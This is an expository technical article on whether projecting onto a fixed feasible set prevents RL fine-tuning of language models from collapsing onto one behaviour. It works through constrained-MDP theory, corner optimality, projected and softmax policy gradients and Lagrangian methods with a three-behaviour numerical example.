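# Can projection onto a fixed feasible set stop RL fine-tuning from collapsing onto one behaviour?

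## What collapse is, and what it means to project onto a feasible set

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after it has learned to predict text and, usually, to answer questions in a conversational format. During RL, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores generally rise, but the answers often become less varied, sometimes so much that a model that used to solve a problem in several ways solves it in only one. Researchers call this loss of variety collapse.

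One possible remedy for collapse comes from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option within stated limits. The developer fixes a set of permitted models in advance, and whenever training moves the model outside the set, projection returns it to the nearest permitted model. Whether this preserves variety depends on which models the set contains.

### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

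A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The resulting distribution over answers, one for each prompt, is the model's *policy*, written π. The policy at the start of RL is the *base model* or *reference model*, written π₀. (Elsewhere "base model" often means the model straight after pretraining. The starting point for RL has usually had some further training on instructions.)

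The score is called the *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main ways of producing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that model's score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the learned model. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

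Most of this training uses *policy-gradient* methods. The model samples several answers, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each, meaning how much better it scored than some baseline, such as the average answer to the same prompt. The update to the model's weights θ is then proportional to

advantage × ∇ log π(answer | prompt),

where the second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. Positive advantages raise an answer's probability and negative ones lower it. Since the samples come from the current policy, common answers get more chances of reinforcement than rare ones, which is one source of concentration.

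### An example with three behaviours

Suppose every answer to some prompt falls into one of three *behaviours*. A behaviour is a class of outputs that count as the same kind of answer, however they are worded. Each behaviour has a reward and a cost, which stands for anything a developer might want to limit, such as computing time or risk of harm.

| Behaviour | Base share | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
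| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The base model's expected reward is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.87. Moving probability from B or C to A always raises it, so without limits the reward-maximising policy gives A all the probability and earns 1.0. The optimum would be the same however small A's lead was, even if B's reward were 0.999.

If A and B instead both earned exactly 1.0, as two correct solutions do under a pass-or-fail check, every mixture of them would be optimal. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) argue that because binary rewards do not favour one correct solution over another, concentration on one comes from the course of training. Collapse can therefore result from where the optimum lies or from the path training takes towards it, and a remedy for one may not fix the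 other.

### Top share, entropy and KL divergence

The simplest measure of concentration is the *top share*, the probability of the most likely behaviour. It is 0.5 for the base model in the example and 1 for the policy that always produces A. Collapse means that the top share rises towards 1 during training.

Much of the literature uses *entropy* instead, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

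H(π) = −Σ π(b) ln π(b),

with the sum running over the behaviours b. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one behaviour has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats for three behaviours, when the shares are equal. The base model in the example has 1.03 nats.

Entropy and top share agree at the extremes but can differ a good deal in between. A policy that gives one behaviour a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over a thousand others has an entropy of 1.02 nats. The base model in the example has almost exactly the same entropy, but its top share is only 0.5. Top share is the safer measure of dominance because a long tail of rare behaviours can keep entropy up while one behaviour dominates.

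*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(b) ln (π(b) / π₀(b)).

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. When they differ, its value can depend on which comes first. For the policy that always produces A, KL(π ‖ π₀) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite because the base model sometimes produces B and C and the collapsed policy never does. KL(π ‖ π₀) penalises a new policy for doing what the old one rarely did, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) penalises it for abandoning what the old one used to do. Lambert notes that the usual penalty in RLHF is KL(π ‖ π₀), so the standard measure of drift is fairly small even when the policy abandons B and C entirely.

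### Tokens, whole outputs and behaviours

All three measures apply to any distribution, and a language model defines several. For *tokens*, we can measure how spread out the next-token distribution is at each position and average over positions. For *whole outputs*, we can measure how probable the most likely complete text is. For *behaviours*, we add up the probabilities of all the texts that count as the same kind of answer.

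A model can be diverse at one level and collapsed at another. If a model always uses method A but has a thousand equally likely ways of wording it, the entropy over whole outputs is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, and no single text has more than a thousandth of the probability, yet the most common behaviour has a share of 1. The reverse can also happen. If the first token of a 500-token solution selects one of three methods, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest of the text is then fixed, the average token entropy is about 0.002 nats. This looks like total collapse on a training chart, although the mix of methods is exactly that of the base model in the example.

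Both kinds of mismatch occur in real models. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that token entropy collapsed while a measure of strategic variety stayed high, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds outputs with varied wording but nearly identical content.

The behaviour level is usually what matters to a user, but it is also the hardest to define. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in technique, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint (coordinate versus synthetic geometry, for instance). When pairs of annotators applied that definition to 80 pairs of solutions, they agreed on 80% of them, which is respectable but leaves room for dispute about where one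 behaviour ends and the next begins. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this dispute by choosing tasks, such as graph colouring, in which a program can identify which valid solution an answer represents.

Researchers have often observed collapse at both ends of this scale. For tokens, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, cite a growing body of research in which entropy drops to a very low level during RLVR. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one such run, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. For behaviours, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, using three training objectives on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to be different solutions after training.

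Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model that has found the right answer should be more confident in it. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on RL for research agents, therefore counts a sustained fall in entropy as premature entropy collapse only when reward plateaus at the same time.

### Feasible sets and projection

A *feasible set* is the set of policies that satisfy some stated limits. The standard framework for limits in RL is the *constrained Markov decision process* (constrained MDP), which *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies to text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and there is a reward and one or more cost functions, each with a budget. The feasible set F contains every policy that keeps each expected total cost within its budget, and the task is to find the policy in F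 with the highest expected reward.

The word "expected" matters. The limit applies to an average, so a policy may produce a costly answer some of the time if cheap answers make up for it. In the example, treating a whole answer as one action, a budget of 0.6 permits exactly those policies for which

1 × π(A) + 0.2 × π(B) ≤ 0.6.

The set contains the base model, which has an expected cost of 0.56, but not the policy that always produces A, which has a cost of 1.

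*Projection* replaces a policy outside the set with the nearest one inside it, where "nearest" depends on the chosen distance. Euclidean projection minimises the sum of squared changes in the shares. KL projection, also called I-projection, chooses the policy in the set that minimises KL(new policy ‖ original policy).

*Projected gradient descent* alternates between taking a gradient step and projecting the result onto the feasible set. The name is used even when the step goes uphill to maximise reward. In the example, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the three shares is the list of rewards, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting their mean of 0.8, so that the shares still sum to one, gives the direction +0.2, +0.1, −0.3. A step of size 0.5 from the base model leads to shares of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Their cost of 0.67 exceeds the budget, and the two projections bring them back to different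 points in the feasible set.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Expected cost | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.870 | 0.560 | 1.03 |
| After the step | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.670 | 0.82 |
| Euclidean projection | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.100 | 0.913 | 0.600 | 0.94 |
| KL projection | 0.516 | 0.419 | 0.065 | 0.926 | 0.600 | 0.88 |

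Euclidean projection adds to or subtracts from each behaviour's share, and here it doubles the share of C. KL projection instead multiplies each share by a factor that shrinks as the cost grows (about 0.66 for A, 0.92 for B and 1 for C), then rescales the total to one. A rare behaviour therefore stays rare under KL projection, and one with zero probability stays at zero. From the fully collapsed policy, KL projection onto this set has no usable answer because every permitted policy is infinitely far away, whereas Euclidean projection would restore B to 0.14 and C to 0.29. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion is still negligible after being multiplied by a modest factor.

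In both rows the projection raised entropy and lowered the top share, but one step is weak evidence that projection protects diversity. A feasible set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. On a convex set, the Euclidean method, repeated with suitable step sizes, converges to a policy that has the highest expected reward in the set. How concentrated that policy is depends on the set and the rewards, and the projections along the way add no diversity of their own.

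Real training is also harder than the example because nobody can write out a language model's distribution over all possible answers and find the nearest permitted distribution. Practical methods therefore approximate the correction or apply it to something easier to handle. Chen and colleagues apply it to the model's internal activations during text generation. They learn a flat-sided region of activation space that corresponds to safe text. When the activations at a chosen layer fall outside this region, their method searches for the smallest change (in the sum of absolute differences) that brings them back in, without changing the weights. This is a true projection, but onto a set of activations, and limiting activations does not by itself limit how often the model produces each kind of answer.

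### Prices, hard limits and moving sets

The main alternative to projection puts a price on violations. The *Lagrangian* method maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − budget),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it when there is slack. Chen and colleagues in fact use a few steps of this kind to approximate their projection, so the two techniques can work together.

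Holding λ constant turns the limit into a *penalty*, which offers a weaker guarantee. At λ = 0.1 in the example, A is worth 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 and B is worth 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88, so the best policy is still all A, which is far over the limit of 0.6. At λ = 0.2 the values are 0.8 and 0.86, and the best policy is all B. A small change in λ has replaced one fully collapsed policy with another. A hard limit of 0.6 rules out all A whatever the rewards are, but it still permits all B.

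The most familiar penalty in RLHF is on drift from the reference model. Lambert gives the objective as expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the reference model and the developer sets β. This sets no hard limit on the divergence, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite amount of drift. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

Penalty coefficients can also adapt during training, as Lagrange multipliers do. Jin and colleagues tested an entropy bonus whose coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each training step where entropy is below a threshold, and shrinks otherwise. In their run, entropy fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. An exact projection onto the set of policies with entropy at or above the threshold would have prevented the initial fall below it.

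A *fixed set* stays the same throughout training, while a *moving set* is re-centred on the latest policy at each update. The best-known moving set is the *trust region*, which limits how far one update may change the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, uses a similar idea. Lambert explains that it compares each sampled action's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the data, and removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a band around 1. A policy can still collapse when every update stays within such a limit. For example, if a rule of this sort held exactly for whole behaviours and let no share grow by more than 20% per update, A's share could go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and, on the fourth update, 1.

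Some methods fall between the two. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) with occasional resets, in which a recent snapshot of the trained model becomes the new reference. NVIDIA introduced the resets because the KL penalty against a static reference can dominate the objective and stall improvement. After each reset, the penalty measures only drift since that reset, not total drift from the original model.

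### The question in exact form

For a given prompt, let T(F) be the highest top share that any policy in the feasible set F can have or approach. If T(F) is less than one, exact projection keeps the top share at or below T(F) for any reward and optimiser. If T(F) equals one, F contains policies that are fully collapsed or arbitrarily close to collapse, so staying inside F does not bound the top share below one.

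The cost limit in the example fails this test because it prevents collapse onto A but not onto B or C. Under a budget of 0.6, A's share can be at most 0.6, with the rest going to C. But the policy that always produces B has a cost of only 0.2, and the one that always produces C has a cost of 0, so both are in the set and T(F) = 1.

One set that passes the test contains every policy that gives no behaviour a share above 0.6. This cap is harder to enforce than to state, because it requires identifying the behaviour each output belongs to. The same cap on individual outputs would be far weaker, since a policy that always produces behaviour A could satisfy it by giving two wordings of A probability 0.5 each. The cap must also hold for each prompt separately. If only the average top share over two prompts had to stay below 0.8, one prompt could collapse completely while the other had a top share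 of 0.5.

Failing the test does not make collapse inevitable, because the best policy in the set may be a mixture, or training may stop well short of the best policy. Either would limit concentration in a particular run, but this protection would depend on the rewards or the optimiser, and a change in either could remove it.

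## Theorems on expected-cost limits: why the best permitted policy is nearly deterministic

A budget of 0.6 on expected cost permits collapse onto B or C, but the best permitted policy might still be a mixture. Theorems on expected-cost limits bound how much mixing is needed: some best policy is deterministic almost everywhere, with at most one exception per limit.

### Why some optimum is at a corner

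With three behaviours, every policy corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies that always produce A, B or C, and the mixtures lie between them. For any number of behaviours, this shape is called the *probability simplex*. A limit on expected cost cuts the triangle along a straight line and removes everything on one side. The remaining policies form a polygon or, with more behaviours, a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners.

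Expected reward is linear in the shares, so moving 0.01 of probability from B to A adds 0.001, whatever the other shares are. From any permitted policy that is not a corner, we can move both ways along some straight line without leaving the set. Reward either rises in one of those directions or stays constant, so we can reach a side of the set without lowering reward. Repeating this within that side, and then within its sides, leads to a corner. That corner's expected reward is at least as high as the starting policy's, so the best corner is a best policy overall.

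The polygon's corners depend on the budget, and the budget of 0.6 gives four. Always producing B earns a reward of 0.9, always producing C earns 0.5, the mixture of 0.6 A and 0.4 C earns 0.8, and the even mixture of A and B earns 0.95. The best policy is therefore the even mixture of A and B. Its largest share is 0.5, compared with 1 for the unconstrained optimum, but it never produces C, which the base model produced a fifth of the time.

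| Cost budget | Best policy (A, B, C) | Top share | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 |

Tightening the budget does not steadily reduce concentration. As the budget falls from 1 to 0.2, the dominant behaviour changes from A to B, with mixtures in between, and below 0.2 it shifts from B to C. A budget of 0.6 would therefore produce a result that looks diverse, while 0.2 would produce total collapse onto B, a lower-cost behaviour than A.

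### Counting the exceptions

A language model chooses its answer token by token, and because the answer's probability is a product, expected reward is not linear in the token probabilities. A change of variables restores linearity. The *occupation measure* q(s, a) records how much of its time a policy spends in state s taking action a. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, use a version that weights later steps less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and scales the total to one. With budgets on the same scale, the constrained MDP becomes a linear program:

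maximise Σ r(s, a) q(s, a), subject to

- Σ c_k(s, a) q(s, a) ≤ budget k, for each of the K costs;
- Σ_a q(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′), for every state s;
- q(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here r is the reward, c_k is the k-th cost, μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The second condition requires the time spent in a state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. Dividing q(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

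The feasible q form a polytope, so the corner argument applies again, and it now also limits how much the policy can randomise. A corner has no more non-zero entries than the number of equations plus the number of limits that hold with equality. Jiang and Ye prove this for an optimal solution of the program above. There is one balance equation per state, and every state the policy visits needs at least one action, so at most K non-zero entries are left over to make the policy random. Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, prove the matching result for continuous-time processes. They count a state with two possible actions as one randomisation and a state with three as two, and show that a corner optimum has at most as many randomisations in total as there are cost limits.

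In a second classical form of the same fact, some optimum is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. Without cost limits, every corner of the set of occupation measures comes from a deterministic policy. A cost limit makes a flat cut through the set, which creates new corners only on the edges it crosses. Each new corner is therefore a mixture of the two old corners at the ends of its edge. Each further cut can add one more policy to the mixture. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove this for non-negative costs in a very general setting. Their "cemetery" is a state in which the process ends and no further costs are incurred. This fits text generation well, since an answer ends when the model emits its end-of-text token. They credit the result for processes that always end in finite expected time to Feinberg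 and Rothblum.

The number of deterministic policies that the best policy may need to mix depends on how many of the limits are independent. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, study a scheduler with a transmission budget for each of K sensors and another for the total. The general theorem would allow a mixture of K + 2 deterministic policies, but they lower the number to K + 1 because the total is the sum of the sensors' transmissions. Budgets on a language model's reasoning tokens, answer tokens and total tokens would likewise count as two limits, not three. They also give an example of a budget at which the best policy has to randomise.

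Multiplier methods aim at the same constrained optimum by another route.

### One limit over ten thousand prompts

Suppose training uses 10,000 equally likely prompts and the developer sets one limit on the cost averaged over all of them. If each whole answer counts as a single action, each prompt is a state, and there are 10,000 balance equations and one limit. By the same count, a corner has at most 10,001 non-zero entries. Each prompt needs at least one of these, so the policy can randomise between two answers on at most one prompt. On the other 9,999, it gives the same answer every time.

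If every prompt offers the behaviours of the example and the average cost may not exceed 0.6, one optimum always produces A on 5,000 prompts and always produces B on the other 5,000. Its average cost is exactly 0.6 and its average reward is 0.95. If the budget were 0.60004 instead, an optimal policy could always produce A on 5,000 prompts, always produce B on 4,999, and choose between them with equal probability on the remaining prompt. The outputs pooled over all prompts would be half A and half B, although the top share on almost every prompt is 1.

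If the prompts are identical, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0) on each of them is equally good. This tie usually disappears when the prompts differ. If A's advantage over B varies from prompt to prompt, the best policy uses A where it brings the most extra reward per unit of extra cost, until it reaches the cost limit, and uses B elsewhere. Only the prompt where it reaches the limit may need a mixture.

Even that exception disappears in the limit of infinitely many prompts. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, consider *atomless* problems, in which no single state has positive probability. They show that for any policy, some deterministic policy has exactly the same expected reward and the same expected costs, for any finite number of costs. They trace the one-step version, which corresponds to choosing whole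 answers, to work by Dvoretzky and colleagues. Real prompt sets are finite, but in the example with 10,000 prompts, always using the lower-cost behaviour on the one mixed prompt reduces average reward by less than 0.00001. Under a few average-cost limits, a developer therefore gains almost no reward by keeping more than one answer per prompt.

### Limits that name the shares

A single average-cost limit can never force the top share below one. The lowest-cost behaviour costs no more than any average of the behaviours, so if any policy meets the limit, the policy that always produces that behaviour does too. Bounding concentration takes at least two limits, which together must exclude every corner of the original triangle. Requiring A's share to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 excludes all three corners. The upper limit rules out always producing A, and the lower limit rules out always producing B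 or always producing C. The best policy is then (0.6, 0.4, 0), and no permitted policy has a top share above 0.6.

A more direct method is to cap every share. With a cap of 0.4, the best policy gives each behaviour as much as the cap allows, starting with the highest reward, until the shares add up to one. The result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Its expected reward is 0.86, less than the base model's 0.87, because the base model exceeds the cap by giving A a share of 0.5. A cap of κ forces the policy to use at least 1/κ behaviours, whatever the rewards are.

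These caps are ordinary linear limits. The cap on A is an expected-cost limit that assigns a cost of 1 to producing A and 0 to producing anything else. The theorem still holds, but three caps allow a mixture of up to four deterministic policies, so it no longer implies that the best policy is nearly deterministic. However, capping three behaviours separately on each of 10,000 prompts requires 30,000 limits, whereas the average-cost budget required only one.

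The counting argument depends on the feasible set having flat sides. A KL limit gives the set a curved boundary, where the best policy can give every behaviour some probability.

### Walking to the corner

The corner argument shows where an optimum is but not how training reaches it. For projected gradient ascent, the example is small enough to work out by hand. *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the Euclidean projection onto the simplex as adding the same number to every entry and then replacing negative entries with zero, with the number chosen so that the result sums to one.

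With no cost limit and a step size of 0.5, the first step from the base shares leads, as before, to (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The second step makes the same changes and leads to (0.7, 0.4, −0.1), which is outside the simplex. Projection sets C to zero and takes 0.05 from each of the others, leaving (0.65, 0.35, 0). C stays at zero from then on. A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, so each later step moves 0.5 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.025 from B to A. After fourteen more steps, at step 16, the policy is all A.

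Liu and colleagues also show exactly when a behaviour vanishes. Its share becomes zero when the amounts by which larger entries exceed its own before projection add up to at least one. C's total was 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 at the first step, so it survived, and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 at the second, so it vanished. By the same condition, a step size of 8 or more would move the policy from the base shares to all A in a single step.

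Projecting onto a smaller feasible set changes the destination.

| Feasible set | Final policy (A, B, C) | Steps | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole simplex | (1, 0, 0) | 16 | 1 |
| Expected cost at most 0.6 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost at most 0.2 | (0, 1, 0) | 7 | 1 |
| Every share at most 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.4 |

With the budget of 0.6, the shares go from (0.525, 0.375, 0.100) after one step to (0.507, 0.464, 0.029) after two and then reach the corner. Projection limits A's share throughout, but C still disappears. With the budget of 0.2, the policy collapses onto B in fewer than half the steps it took to collapse onto A without any limit.

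The example has only one decision and exact gradients. For general MDPs with finitely many states and actions, still with exact gradients, Liu and colleagues prove that projected policy gradient reaches an optimal policy in finitely many steps at any constant step size. Earlier guarantees were weaker. For instance, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) covers one small step size and applies only to the best policy found along the way. These theorems, which concern projection onto the whole simplex, show that projection does not in itself slow collapse and can set a probability to exactly zero.

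### Softmax policies and network weights

A language model computes a score z_b, called a *logit*, for each option b and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, π(b) = exp(z_b) / Σ exp(z). Finite scores never give a probability of exactly zero, so a softmax policy can approach a corner but not reach it.

It also approaches slowly. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit of b is

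π(b) × (reward of b − average reward),

which shrinks as the policy concentrates. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that after t steps the shortfall in reward is at most of order 1/t, and they give a lower bound of the same order. Liu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, extend this to every constant step size: softmax policy gradient converges, but never at the geometric rate at which the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step. In the example, sixteen softmax steps of size 0.5 from the base shares bring A to about 0.65, and it takes hundreds more to reach 0.99. The two kinds of step are not directly comparable, since one changes probabilities and the other changes logits. The softmax policy nevertheless has the same limit, all A, and a top share of 0.99 is collapse for any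 practical purpose.

In a network, the logits depend on millions or billions of shared weights, and applying the projection to those weights changes three things.

The corner argument does not apply to a limit on the weights themselves. A developer could keep the weights within a fixed distance of the base model's weights, which is easy to enforce by shortening any change that exceeds that distance. The permitted weights form a ball, but the policies they produce form a curved and generally non-convex set, and expected reward is not linear in the weights.

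Such a ball keeps the top share below one, since every behaviour the model can produce keeps some probability, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. If each of the three logits in the example could move by at most 1, A's share could not exceed 0.88. Small changes compound over long answers. If each token's log-probability can rise by up to 0.01, the log-probability of a 500-token answer can rise by up to 5, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 148.

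The last change is that prompts interact. *On Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (2020) points out that when the variables are the probabilities, the projected update can be done separately for each state. With shared weights, a correction for one prompt alters the answers to others. The optimum for 10,000 prompts also requires the network to distinguish prompts that should get A from those that should get B. A network that cannot tell two prompts apart must give both the same mixture, so limited capacity can preserve some randomness that the theorem's optimal policy lacks.

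### Ties, and a 2026 proof of collapse

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimum is nearly deterministic, but not that every optimum is. This distinction matters most when several behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0.5, with no cost limit. Projected ascent from the base shares goes to (0.583, 0.383, 0.033) and then to (0.6, 0.4, 0), where it stops because the gradient is the same for A and B. This end point is optimal but is not a corner.

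Jiang and Ye's algorithm could reach a different policy on the same problem, because it is designed to find a corner. It tries removing each state-action pair in turn and leaves the pair out if the estimated best reward stays the same, to within the estimation error. With A and B tied, it would discard one of them. The theorem doesn't determine whether a tie ends in a mixture or a single behaviour, since that depends on the algorithm.

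Ma, Wen and colleagues overlook this distinction in a recent proof of collapse. Their paper, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), aims to explain why RLVR makes models overconfident. They consider one prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, so expected reward is the total probability of the correct answers. Their proposition is that, without an explicit entropy term, any optimal solution gives probability 1 to a single answer text. They prove it with the corner argument. The objective is linear and the simplex is a polytope, so an optimum lies at a corner, and every corner gives probability 1 to a single text.

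That shows only that a collapsed optimum exists. The longer proof in their appendix contains the counterexample. It derives the conditions for an optimum and finds that any distribution confined to correct answers satisfies them. It then concludes that an optimum at a corner puts all probability on one text, which is a narrower claim than the proposition. The proof therefore supports the view of d'Aliberti and colleagues that, under pass-or-fail rewards, the course of training determines the choice among correct solutions.

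The proposition does hold when one answer has strictly the highest reward. RLHF is closer to this case, because exact ties between the learned scores of different texts should be rare. Without a KL penalty or some other restraint, the only optimal policy is then to always produce the highest-scoring text.

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

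This shows that the model became more certain of what it wrote, but it is weak evidence that it converged on a single text. The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities. By that definition, the starting value of 0.88 would mean that the untrained model already wrote nearly the same solution, word for word, almost every time, which is hard to believe when solutions could run to 3,000 tokens. The figure is more likely a per-token average. In that case, a typical 1,000-token solution would still have a probability of only about two in a billion after training, so the model could still write many different texts.

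## Lagrangian methods: theory and language-model alignment runs

Developers who train language models under cost limits usually adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, and train the policy with ordinary RL under that penalty. They seldom project the policy itself. In the example with a budget of 0.6, the best permitted policy is an even mixture of A and B. A multiplier method can find the correct multiplier for that mixture and still not produce a policy that mixes A and B evenly.

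### Alternating between policy and price

Training alternates between two steps. The policy step raises the Lagrangian, expected reward − λ × (expected cost − budget), while λ stays fixed, either by solving for the best policy or by taking a few gradient steps. The multiplier step then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + s × (expected cost − budget)),

where s is a step size. Taking the maximum is itself a projection, since it returns a negative λ to the nearest non-negative number. Multiplier methods therefore do project onto a fixed set, but it is a set of prices. The policy is free to leave its own feasible set during training.

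As λ rises, the best policy in the example switches from all A to all B at λ = 0.125, then to C at λ = 2. At exactly λ = 0.125, reward minus penalty is 0.875 for both A and B, so every mixture of the two is equally good, including those that exceed the budget.

Suppose the policy step finds the best policy each time, λ starts at 0, and s is 0.1. A policy of all A exceeds the budget by 0.4, so λ rises by 0.04 per round until it reaches 0.16. The policy then switches to all B, which is 0.4 under budget, and λ falls back to 0.12. From then on, the policy alternates between all A and all B. Over each pair of rounds, the average cost is 0.6 and the average reward is 0.95, the same as at the constrained optimum. But every individual policy has a top share of 1, and half of them exceed the budget. With a smaller step of s = 0.01, λ alternates between 0.124 and 0.128, but the policy still switches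 completely.

Practical methods take gradient steps, which turn these sudden switches into gradual swings. Once C has disappeared, the Lagrangian simplifies to 0.95 − 0.8xy, where A's share is 0.5 + x and the multiplier is 0.125 + y. A's share falls when the multiplier is too high (y > 0), and the multiplier rises when A's share is too high (x > 0), so the pair circles the solution without approaching it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that in problems of this form, each simultaneous gradient step moves the pair further from the solution.

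In the example, the growth stops because λ cannot go below zero. With very small steps of equal size, A's share ends up swinging between 0.375 and 0.625. The width of the swing grows with the square root of the ratio of the policy's step size to the multiplier's. Once the policy's step is 16 times the multiplier's, A's share swings between 0 and 1.

### The monitoring problem

Multiplier methods can fail in the same way when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves among three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability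 in every region, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each.

A Lagrangian method turns the requirements into rewards: 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R0 at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the other two regions. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best policy stays in the corresponding region forever. The mixed policy is optimal only when both multipliers are exactly 1, but then every region gives the same reward and every policy is equally good, so no fixed weighting makes the mixed policy uniquely optimal.

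The optimal multipliers give the correct best value but do not determine the policy. In the three-behaviour example, the highest possible Lagrangian at λ = 0.125 is 0.95, the same as the constrained optimum's reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this ambiguity to be common. With fixed weights, at least one best policy is always deterministic, but a constrained problem with K limits may need a mixture of up to K + 1 deterministic policies. When it does, a deterministic policy and the mixture must have the same Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers.

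In their simulation, the agent's probability of staying in R1 jumped from 0 to 1 as λ₁ crossed 1, near the end of a run of 1,000 short episodes. Neither policy meets the requirements on its own, although the average over all episodes does. When they replaced the exact policy step with gradient steps, the policy took roughly 8,000 episodes to switch after λ₁ crossed 1, and the delay made the temporary shortfalls larger.

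Their remedy replaces the single fixed policy with one that takes the multipliers as part of its state. They train this policy to respond well to any multiplier values, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent runs. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen short of one requirement, and a large shortfall makes the agent switch behaviour. They prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size. In a test with four regions and requirements of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

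For a language model, this remedy would mean supplying λ as an extra input and updating it between conversations. Users as a group would see both A and B, but at any moment the model would produce only one. Choosing a saved version of the model at random for each query would give a true mixture, but would require storing every version. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, averaging policies is different from averaging their parameters.

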